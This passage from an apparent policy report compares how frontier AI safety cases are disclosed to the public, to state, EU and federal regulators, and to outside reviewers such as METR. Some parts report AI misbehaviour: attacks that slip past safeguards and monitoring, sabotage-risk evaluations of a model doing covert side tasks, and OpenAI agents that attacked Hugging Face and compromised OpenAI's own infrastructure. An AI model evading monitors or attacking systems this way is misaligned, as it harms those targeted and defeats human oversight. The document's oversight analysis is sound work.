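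Now suppose it publishes all the figures but omits the assumption that attacks that get past the safeguards are no harder to notice than others. The arithmetic is correct, since 2 per cent times 10 per cent is 0.2 per cent, but the 50 attacks in the trial were not the ones that had beaten the safeguards. A request disguised as routine security work might fool both the safeguards and the monitoring for the same reason. If every attack that got past the safeguards also escaped the monitoring, the true figure would be 2 per cent, twice the limit that the safety case claims. Readers need to see the assumption to test the conclusion, and attackers would learn almost nothing from it.

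Steps and assumptions should therefore nearly always be public, even when the evidence is not. Occasionally a step is itself hazardous, for example if it explains exactly why a certain disguise works. The developer can then state it more generally and ask the outside reviewer to confirm that the general version supports the same conclusion.

The NeurIPS proposal does this with a "claim inventory", in which researchers would state each safety claim's scope, the material needed to evaluate it, the level of disclosure they want, and any uncertainty. In the proposal's example, an invented paper has claims at three levels. A claim about weapons goes to a confidential panel, a refusal rate on a public set of prompts is open to everyone, and a claim that 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation of incidents appears only as context. METR already reviews documents in parts, and published separate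 reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on October 20 and November 5.

The monitoring claim in that illustration is only context because the proposal's "right-scaling" rule forbids resting a safety conclusion on evidence that no outsider may check. Under this rule, if the developer in the invented safety case let no outsider examine the monitoring trial, it would have to drop the 0.2 per cent figure and rely on the safeguards alone. Their failure rate of 2 per cent does not support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100. The developer therefore has a reason to let an outsider examine the trial, since it could not otherwise support its conclusion.

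### Four published schemes

Researchers were sorting safety information by recipient before the current state laws existed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report to governments, to one another and to independent experts, but included no version for the public. Three proposals from 2026 add a public version.

| Scheme | Levels | Recipients | Who assigns the level | How to contest it |
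|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Three categories: development and deployment; risks and harms; mitigations | Governments only for development and deployment; governments, participating developers and independent experts for the rest | The developer, by category | No procedure |
| *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* | Public summary; confidential report | Everyone; trusted evaluators and regulators | The developer, for now | No procedure |
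| *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* | Public; controlled; restricted | Everyone; a confidential panel or approved auditors; nobody outside | The researchers, subject to checks by reviewers and the panel | Researchers can appeal |
| *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* | Public; public with redactions; controlled access; delayed release | Everyone; everyone; vetted third parties; everyone, later | A committee that includes the researcher and outsiders | A public challenge brings a second review by a fresh committee |

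Sorting by category does not always settle who may see the unfixed weaknesses in the invented case. In their cybersecurity example, Kolt and colleagues let only governments see the list of known vulnerabilities in the software used to build or run a model, but they let other developers and independent experts see the results of bounty programmes as well. If a bounty hunter finds a flaw in the software that runs the model, the two rules conflict. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and draw no precise line between them. Someone would have to settle the conflict by asking what each recipient could do with that particular flaw.

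The 2024 scheme gives more weight to rival developers as an audience than later schemes do. A rival may have the same weakness as the reporting company and could fix it if warned. Kolt and colleagues would share risk information only with developers that contribute some of their own, and would remove the reporting company's name where that protects its reputation. Governments would still see the name. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may be able to guess the company from the evaluations it ran.

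*Epistemic Norms* has the most detailed procedure for deciding whether to restrict an item. The committee fills in a five-part form covering who could misuse the item and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether milder measures would work, which level applies, and when to reconsider. A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. The members then sign a public log entry by name. If someone challenges the decision, a second committee reviews it, and at least half of its members must be new.

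Two features weaken the procedure. The researcher whose work is at issue sits on the original committee, and a company's own safety staff can take the external expert's seat where the subject is proprietary, although a named external reviewer must still take part for claims to reduce catastrophic risk. The levels also mix limits on who may read something (controlled access) with limits on when (delayed release). The list of unfixed weaknesses needs both controlled access and delayed release, because reviewers should see it now and the public should see it after the repairs.

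The NeurIPS panel would sign its statements by role rather than by name, making it harder for readers to judge the panel's record. Its sanctions are stronger. Researchers who refuse to move a claim to a more open level would get a visible "Restricted Claim" label on their paper, and those who sought confidential review in bad faith could have their paper rejected. But the pilot would cover at most five papers per review cycle, and each would take an estimated 40 to 60 hours. Checking a full safety case for a frontier model would probably take longer.

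Nobody can reject a safety case that a company posts on its own website unless a regulator or a contract gives them that power. Without such a check, developers will in practice be closest to the scheme in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which lets them decide what to make public until the risks of disclosure are clearer. The paper acknowledges that outsiders without access to internal models may be unable to confirm what a report says. Its most useful idea for deciding what belongs in each version is the distinction between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations. Describing how a company trains its model will generally not expose a specific vulnerability, but describing a particular filter might.

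### The invented case at each tier

One reasonable way to divide the invented safety case is this:

| Part of the case | Public and journalists | Regulator | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument and assumptions | In full | In full | In full |
| Capability result | 14 of 40, and how hard the exercises were | The same, with a summary of each exercise | The exercises and transcripts, without copying |
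| Safeguard test | 10 of 500, how testers chose the attempts, and the rate for the worst type of attack, unnamed | Results for each type, named | All 500 attempts and the model's answers |
| Monitoring procedure | What staff do with flagged conversations; 5 of 50 attacks missed | The full procedure, except the software's exact settings | The settings, the trial records and a chance to test the software |
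| Unfixed weaknesses | How many, how serious, and when the rest will be public | A description of each and the repair plan | The full list, without copying |
| Reviewer's opinion | Conclusions, caveats and a statement on the redactions | In full | In full, with the developer's reply |

The public version includes the actual failure rates, which even evaluators would not receive at the minimal level of disclosure in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Readers can check whether the conclusion would follow if the evidence were accurate, but they cannot tell whether the tests took place as described.

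The reviewer can read the 500 exchanges and might find that the testers had counted partly harmful answers as refusals, which the totals would not reveal. She also needs the monitoring software's settings, because the trial used only 50 attacks and she may want to try others. *Expanding External Access* warns that such comprehensive disclosure could leak details that would help attackers, such as sets of adversarial prompts, so she inspects the most dangerous items without taking copies.

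In this version the regulator gets less raw material than the reviewer. It can decide whether a repair date is acceptable without seeing the steps that exploit a weakness, and every extra copy of those steps could leak. The regulator needs the right to ask for the rest if the developer misses that date or the reviewer objects. An agency with its own technical staff might reasonably want everything in the reviewer's column from the start.

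In the public version, the developer delays publishing the unfixed weaknesses. It sets a publication date so that anyone can notice if it misses it. If the developer finds that it cannot repair a weakness, it should say so and rewrite the safety case to treat that weakness as permanent.

The reviewer's opinion may quote an attack that still works, so it also needs a public version. The reviewer should write this version herself, because a developer shortening the opinion could easily drop the condition from a sentence such as "adequate, provided the monitoring trial was realistic".

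### What "98 per cent refused" tells a reader

The public row for the safeguard test gives the number of successful attempts, "10 of 500", rather than "98 per cent refused". The percentage would sound more reassuring, but it would be the same if 1 of 50 attempts had succeeded, which would be much weaker evidence.

Statisticians express the difference with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of failure rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. At the lower end of the exact interval, a test would produce at least as many successful attacks as the developer saw only 2.5 per cent of the time. At the upper end, it would produce that many or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. For 1 success in 50, the upper end is the value of *p* that solves

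(1 − *p*)^50 + 50*p*(1 − *p*)^49 = 0.025

The first term is the chance of no successes and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution, about 10.6 per cent, is the upper end of the interval, and the lower end is about 0.05 per cent. For 10 successes in 500, the interval runs from about 1.0 to 3.6 per cent. A reader who sees only "98 per cent refused" therefore cannot tell whether a failure rate of 10 per cent is still plausible.

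This can decide whether the safety case holds. The monitoring trial was small too, and missing 5 attacks out of 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22 per cent. A cautious reader might multiply the two upper ends. With 500 attempts at the safeguards, that gives about 0.8 per cent, which is still below the promised 1 in 100. With 50 attempts it gives about 2.3 per cent, and the claim fails. (Both calculations still assume that attacks that beat the safeguards are no harder to notice.)

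Withholding the sample size protects very little. An attacker who saw it would learn how often the testers tried, but not what they tried or what worked. A competitor might learn roughly how much effort the company puts into testing. Under the NeurIPS proposal, researchers would be asked to report an interval or another measure of uncertainty with every numerical safety claim.

Besides the sample size, the public version should explain how the testers chose their attempts, which they can do without publishing the attempts themselves. The published interval is reliable only if the 500 attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers will do. But the testers may have written ten versions of each of 50 requests. If all ten versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides little more evidence than 50 independent attempts would, and the interval is far too narrow.

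## What regulators receive and how they must protect it

In the invented safety case, the regulator read the whole argument, the results for each type of attack and the plan for fixing the weaknesses. The European Union now asks frontier developers for something close to that when they put a model on the market. California and New York ask for much less: a periodic summary in which the developer describes the risks from models it uses internally. Developers voluntarily share most of the safety material that US federal agencies receive.

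### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, created the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The act covers catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. When it uses a model internally, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk. It must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. The act doesn't specify what the summaries must contain, though it lists four things that an incident report must include.

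The hacking model in the invented case was meant for release, so its developer would publish a summary of the safety case, and the Office of Emergency Services would receive nothing further. California's government has only the publicly available documents on the risks of a released model.

Internal use deserves separate treatment because a model that never leaves the company may have no public document. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were instances of an unreleased research model.

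An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, lawmakers replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify any such limit on public access, so the act includes a finding that these assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety. That is a reason to keep hazardous passages from the public, but it does not explain why the state should see only a summary.

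Inside the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with "a specific need to know" may read the summaries, and the office must take all necessary precautions to prevent others from reading them. The summaries are also exempt from the Public Records Act, under which people can request documents from state agencies. The exemption covers each summary as a whole, including any parts that would be harmless to publish. A requester might still be able to find out which developers filed and when, since the exemption applies to the summaries themselves, but nobody has to publish such a list. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents, but it doesn't have to produce one on the summaries.

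The rules on onward sharing have a gap because the act does not expressly give the internal-use summaries to the state's Attorney General, the only official who can sue to recover the act's civil penalties. The office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and reports from employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the act does not list the summaries among the documents they may share. A cautious official would probably conclude that the agency that reads the summaries may not pass them on.

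When a developer redacts a document that it publishes under SB 53, it must keep the removed text for five years, but the act does not require it to give that text to the state or show it to an official who asks. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the text by subpoena during an investigation or in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem. The state has even less assurance of getting the full assessments behind the quarterly summaries, because the five-year rule covers only redactions to published documents.

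SB 53 gives developers a legal reason to write honest summaries. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Proving a violation would require comparing the summary with the assessment, and at present only people who work for the developer can do that. The law protects certain employees who take their concerns to the Attorney General, so enforcement may depend on one of them coming forward.

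The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a military contract forbade a developer from discussing how it used a model, California's summary might have to omit that use.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the amendment that finalized its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced most of the original law with language close to California's. Large developers will send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the new Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

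The state gave up some access in the process. JD Supra describes what appears to be the earlier text, under which developers would have sent redacted copies of their safety protocols to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The bill passed in June 2025 would also have let both bodies see the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The final version does not include that right. As in California, developers must keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years, but the act does not require them to show it to anyone.

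New York's office still has more discretion than California's. A developer that wants a different filing schedule needs the office's agreement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for the first three months of 2027 would be due by April 30. The office can also write regulations, and the act allows it to consider further reporting requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frontier AI frameworks. It could plausibly use this power to ask for more than a summary. SB 53 lets California's office issue regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, so a similar change there would probably need new legislation.

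Each large developer must also register and name three contacts for the office. The first is "responsible for receiving inquiries" about the act, but the act does not require the company to answer them.

The wording on internal access is slightly looser than California's. The office must take reasonable precautions to limit the reports to "personnel authorized to know the information", and it decides whom to authorize. It may share the summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who enforces the act. It may weigh the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing them but doesn't have to, whereas California's officials must "strongly consider" such risks before they pass on an incident report.

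New York's public records exemption seems to cite the wrong section. It covers reports of internal-use assessments made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. In California's law, the exemption cites the section that contains the duty. New York's drafters probably moved the duty to another section and forgot to change the number in the exemption. A court might well read the exemption as the legislature evidently meant it. If the court took the number literally, the office would have to rely on the state's general exemption for business records, which applies when release would cause substantial injury to a company's competitive position. Passages that were only embarrassing could then become public. The legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

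A second difficulty arises when a summary leaves the state. The RAISE Act exempts reports from New York's records law when the office passes them to another government body, but New York cannot override other governments' records laws. If the office sent a summary to a federal agency, the Freedom of Information Act would apply to the agency's copy. California's exemption covers assessments submitted under California's own act, so a summary from New York might need some other protection. Narayan argues that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential safety reports between states. A secure platform would protect the reports in transit, but the states would still need to agree on how to handle them after they arrive.

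### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and keep documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

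The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, details what to submit. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires a Safety and Security Model Report for each model it covers. The report has to include:

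- a description of the model, how the developer built it and how it is supposed to behave;
- a justification of why its risks are acceptable, with the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
- the results of the risk assessment, including uncertainties and assumptions, and the measures that reduce the risks;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more if the AI Office asks for them;
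- available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality duties allow, or an explanation of why there were none.

The second item effectively makes the model report a safety case, because the developer must commit to the conclusion that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives the report by the time the developer places the model on the market. The developer may redact it only where national security law requires. That exception could matter for American companies, since the US government may classify the results of tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

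The random samples let the AI Office check a little of the evidence for itself. In the invented case, 10 of 500 attempts to get harmful help succeeded, so five attempts drawn at random would include at least one success only about 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98^5). The samples are more likely to expose careless grading. If the testers had wrongly counted 100 partly harmful answers as refusals, five samples would include at least one of them about 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^5), and a suspicious official could then ask for more samples.

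The developer must keep the supporting records for at least ten years, and the AI Office can demand them. The Commission has been able to enforce such demands since August 2, 2026. Developers' duties began a year earlier, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must include its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model.

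A developer that refuses, or supplies incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same company would face at most $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for a repeated violation in New York.

The European system is weaker on models that a company uses only internally. Developers must submit the model report when they put a model on the market, so an internal model may never require one. American state law has roughly the opposite emphasis, since California and New York receive summaries about internal use but no private account of a released model. An official who wanted to understand everything a developer was running would need both sets of documents, and neither regime guarantees that any official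 will have both.

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, and to protect the interests of public security and of investigations. This duty also covers experts who work on the Commission's behalf. Authorities may request only information that is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The article does not limit access to named staff or to those with a need to know, but the EU's founding treaties oblige officials to protect professional secrets even after they leave their posts.

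Article 78 preserves the authorities' right to exchange information with each other and issue warnings. The Commission and national governments may also share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Regulators in Brussels may hold the most detailed official account of a Californian company's model, and California's regulators would need such an agreement, or the company's cooperation, to read it.

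The EU has no blanket exemption from public access for these reports. Regulation 1049/2001 lets EU citizens and residents request documents held by the Commission, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection or investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If these exceptions cover only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. It normally consults the company but makes the decision itself.

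In principle, then, someone in Europe can argue that a particular passage is harmless or that the public urgently needs it, while California's exemption allows neither argument. In practice the difference may be smaller, because EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of investigation files, such as those on cartels and state aid, are confidential, without examining every document. It is unclear whether a similar presumption would cover model reports that developers file routinely.

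### US federal agencies

The federal government has no equivalent of the model report. Developers have mostly shared safety material with it voluntarily, for example when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tests their models. Once an agency holds the material, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that comes from outside the government and is "privileged or confidential". Whether most of a safety case would stay private depends on what "confidential" means.

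For decades, courts generally used a test from *National Parks v. Morton*, a 1974 appeals court decision. Under this test, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. In 1992 the same court adopted an easier test for information that companies had supplied voluntarily. Such information was confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public.

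The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop took through the federal food stamp programme. The lower courts found that release would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm and ordered the department to hand over the figures. A trade association for food retailers took the case to the Supreme Court and won six to three. The majority held that the ordinary meaning of "confidential" does not require harm. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. The three dissenting justices would have required genuine harm to the owner's economic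 or business interests.

The decision matters most for findings that are embarrassing but of little use to a competitor, because the current definition can protect them if the company has consistently kept them private. Suppose the developer of the hacking model gave a federal agency its full safety case, including a colleague's written objection that the monitoring trial was unrealistic. Under the 1974 test, the developer would have had to show how rivals could use the objection to compete with it, because courts did not count bad publicity as competitive harm. Now it can point out that it never publishes internal objections and that the agency promised to keep this one private.

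Information that the developer has already published is still not confidential, and the agency must still release any part of the document that it can reasonably separate from the protected parts. Since 2016, agencies have also had to release exempt information unless they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or another law forbids disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that, for Exemption 4, this means harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. The ruling restores part of the harm requirement that the Supreme Court had removed, though the harm need not come from a competitor. A developer and a newspaper would probably have to argue in court over whether losing customers who read the objection would count as such harm.

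Before releasing business information, an agency usually has to notify the company, which can object and then sue to prevent the release. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses protected business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. SB 53 and the RAISE Act include no penalty of their own for an official who leaks a summary.

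Exemption 4 is meant for commercial information, so it is poorly suited to protecting hazardous information. A method for defeating a weapons filter counts as commercial information if the company has a business interest in it, as it usually would. If a government laboratory discovered the same method in its own research, the agency would need another exemption, such as the one for classified information. None of the exemptions allows an agency to withhold documents from Congress, which can publish what it receives.

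### Summaries, staff and thieves

The New York and California laws let the developer decide what the state needs to know, and a truthful summary can still leave out how small a trial was. Both laws require state offices to review incident reports, but neither requires anyone to review the internal-use summaries, so an office could comply by storing them safely without reading them.

Giving officials a right to inspect the full assessment behind any summary would fix much of this. They could read it on the developer's premises or computers, so the state would not need to store another copy. Developers may reply that the summaries are a first step and that officials can ask for more in conversation. A cooperative company might agree to such requests, but the companies that most need checking are the least likely to.

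Even if the law gave officials everything, they would need the expertise to understand it. In September 2026, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that the first full-time hire at New York's office was the deputy director for the RAISE Act, with more staff to follow. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has founded a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, and that the centre will work with the office to review developers' safety frameworks. The centre's researchers would presumably also need the office's authorization to read the confidential summaries.

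New York at least has a way to pay for more staff. Large developers will share the office's running costs. California's law has no such arrangement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Industry funding carries less risk of capture here than it might seem, because the department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision, and a developer cannot withhold its share because it dislikes a finding. The office is therefore in a stronger position than an outside reviewer who hopes the developer will invite her back.

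Hiring reviewers may be a bigger obstacle for states than the amount of reading. If ten large developers filed every quarter, each state would receive 40 summaries a year. The NeurIPS proposal estimated 40 to 60 hours for the confidential review of one paper. At that rate, reading the full assessments behind the summaries would take 1,600 to 2,400 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Real assessments would surely take longer than a conference paper, perhaps several times as long, so a state might need a handful of specialists, whom the developers also want to hire and can pay more.

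The third weakness is theft. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents from Pfizer and BioNTech's application for approval of their Covid vaccine. Some of the stolen material appeared online the next month, and the agency said the thieves had altered some of the correspondence before it was posted. A regulator in that position has to defend a document while explaining that parts of it are fake. In January 2024 an intruder entered a system at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose job includes protecting other civilian agencies from hackers. Chemical plants had used the system to file their security plans and assessments of their own vulnerabilities. The agency found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, but still warned the companies that their files might have been exposed.

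Neither case involved AI, and neither can be used to estimate the risk to an AI regulator. But they show that confidential information may not be safe even when a competent agency has a legal duty to protect it. The AI Office's collection is probably a more attractive target than California's because it contains near-complete reports from several developers, so a thief could compare their safeguards and choose the weakest. California's summaries should contain much less that helps an attacker, though a rival or a foreign government would be interested in their information about unreleased models.

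This is the best argument for giving regulators only summaries, but it applies to only a few kinds of content, such as the steps that exploit an unfixed weakness. It hardly applies to a safety case's assumptions, the size of its tests or a colleague's objection, all of which California and New York let the developer omit.

| | California | New York, from January 1, 2027 | European Union | US federal agencies |
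|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority gets | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | The same; the office may consider requiring more | From Code signatories, a full model report for each covered model on the market; other documents on request | Mostly what developers choose to share |
| What stays with the developer | Full assessments; unredacted copies of published documents, for five years | The same | Supporting records, for at least ten years, which the AI Office can demand | Whatever it has not shared |
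| Who may read it | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff whom the office authorizes | Commission staff and appointed experts, under a duty of confidentiality | Agency staff, with criminal penalties for unlawful disclosure |
| Public records requests | Exempt as a whole | Apparently meant to be exempt, but the act cites the wrong section | No blanket exemption; the Commission can refuse on commercial, security or investigative grounds | Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information; the agency releases the rest |
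| Onward sharing | No express permission | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | National authorities; foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | Other agencies, subject to the terms of sharing; Congress |
| Largest penalty for the developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for declining to share voluntarily |

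## Outside reviewers who see confidential material

The law gives state offices little beyond summaries, which they may lack the staff to question. Outside reviewers often have the expertise and sometimes the full text, but they usually see only what the developer has agreed to show them. An auditor checks a company's claims or conduct against a standard, and an evaluator tests its models and safeguards directly. A vetted researcher pursues her own question after an authority has approved her and her project.

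The value of outside reviewers' work depends largely on four terms: what they may see, who chooses and pays them, whether the developer may edit or delay their report, and whether they may say that a redaction hides something important. A developer that can hold back reports can make the published ones misleading as a group without editing any of them. Suppose half of a company's reviews are unfavourable and it blocks four in five of those. Five in six of the published reviews will then be favourable, though each may be honest.

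### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or of sections of them. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public version could not have caught this.

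METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By publication it had completed one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer model. The exchange still changed the report considerably. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

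METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) describes a published result that was probably wrong. Anthropic had reported how well Claude Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The disclosure made the model look slightly safer, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to suspect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

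The May review dealt with the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had first given other answers. When Anthropic followed up with them, one never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. A larger flaw was that the most reassuring answer employees could choose was a chance of "<50%", which could mean 1 per cent or 49 per cent.

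METR found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish the report's conclusion. It still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Readers therefore learned that the case for low risk depended on facts outside the report.

METR published two versions of this review, one reviewing the report as it stood and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections. An appendix to the second version lists the objections METR dropped because it expected those corrections, so readers of either version can find the error.

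### What METR said about the redactions

The redactions in the pilot report covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the status of internal research. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance. It named only the passages on differences between models as material to its own assessment, and recommended that Anthropic summarise them. Readers of the final report learned that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but they were not given the figure. They could not check the estimate, but they knew that part of the argument depended on it.

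The March report had five redactions, four of them labelled as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The fifth was labelled as a matter of public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five in full would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding, but that some information in one of them could have been published with little downside. Only someone with the unredacted report could have raised these minor objections.

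By May there were no redactions for METR to assess, but the section still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, the survey, and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR acknowledges in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not examine whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. A rule that covers only redactions has a serious gap, because a company can avoid redacting a sensitive passage by never writing it into the report. Reviewers therefore need to be able to comment on omissions too.

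### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, makes external review compulsory only when a risk report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that coincides with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress probably linked to automated research.
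- It is "significantly redacted", so that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

An unredacted report on a highly capable model does not require outside review, which is defensible because everyone can read the report. But a heavily redacted report on a slightly weaker model does not require it either, even though the public can't see the redacted evidence. Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 below the capability threshold for compulsory review, so its invitation to METR was voluntary.

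The employee responsible for the policy, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each judge that a report is significantly redacted. The employee and the chief executive also give the report final approval, so the Trust, an independent body that helps appoint the board, is the more convincing check. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of any risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. The review it requests may be private, however.

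Reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also says that review teams should not depend "entirely" on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. A firm that earned four-fifths of its income from AI developers could pass that test. The policy has no rule on who pays for the review.

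Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board, and asks for their public comments within 30 days. METR's May review appeared nine weeks after the work began, so the 30-day deadline may be hard to meet. Anthropic may also divide the report among several reviewers. Each section then goes to a specialist, but the biology reviewer might never see the monitoring evidence that the biology section relies on, and no one outside the company has to read the whole argument.

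Anthropic's July policy gives reviewers more freedom to publish than METR had in the spring. Reviewers must protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. In March and May, Anthropic could block publication entirely. METR said that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions. Anthropic has given up its veto if it follows the July policy as written.

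The veto was less dangerous while it lasted because Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, outsiders could have asked why. METR gave the companies in its Frontier Risk Report more freedom, letting any company withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies took part, and readers cannot tell whether any others started and withdrew.

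Separately, Anthropic promises that about once a year a third party will check whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not cover whether those procedures led to good decisions.

### Six days at OpenAI

Reviewing an incident requires different access from reviewing a report. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning.

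OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and the team answered seven specific questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The team could therefore describe the attack in detail, but could not establish whether it was part of a longer pattern or whether OpenAI's remedy would work. The team also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or try to confirm its claims.

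METR had set a much higher standard in July. According to The Decoder, it said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. In August the team had many transcripts and answers from staff, but could not run the main model.

After two days, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had put together its data, and the company invited the team back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and they learned only on the last visit that it was an agent's name. If the work had ended on schedule, they might well have published that mistake.

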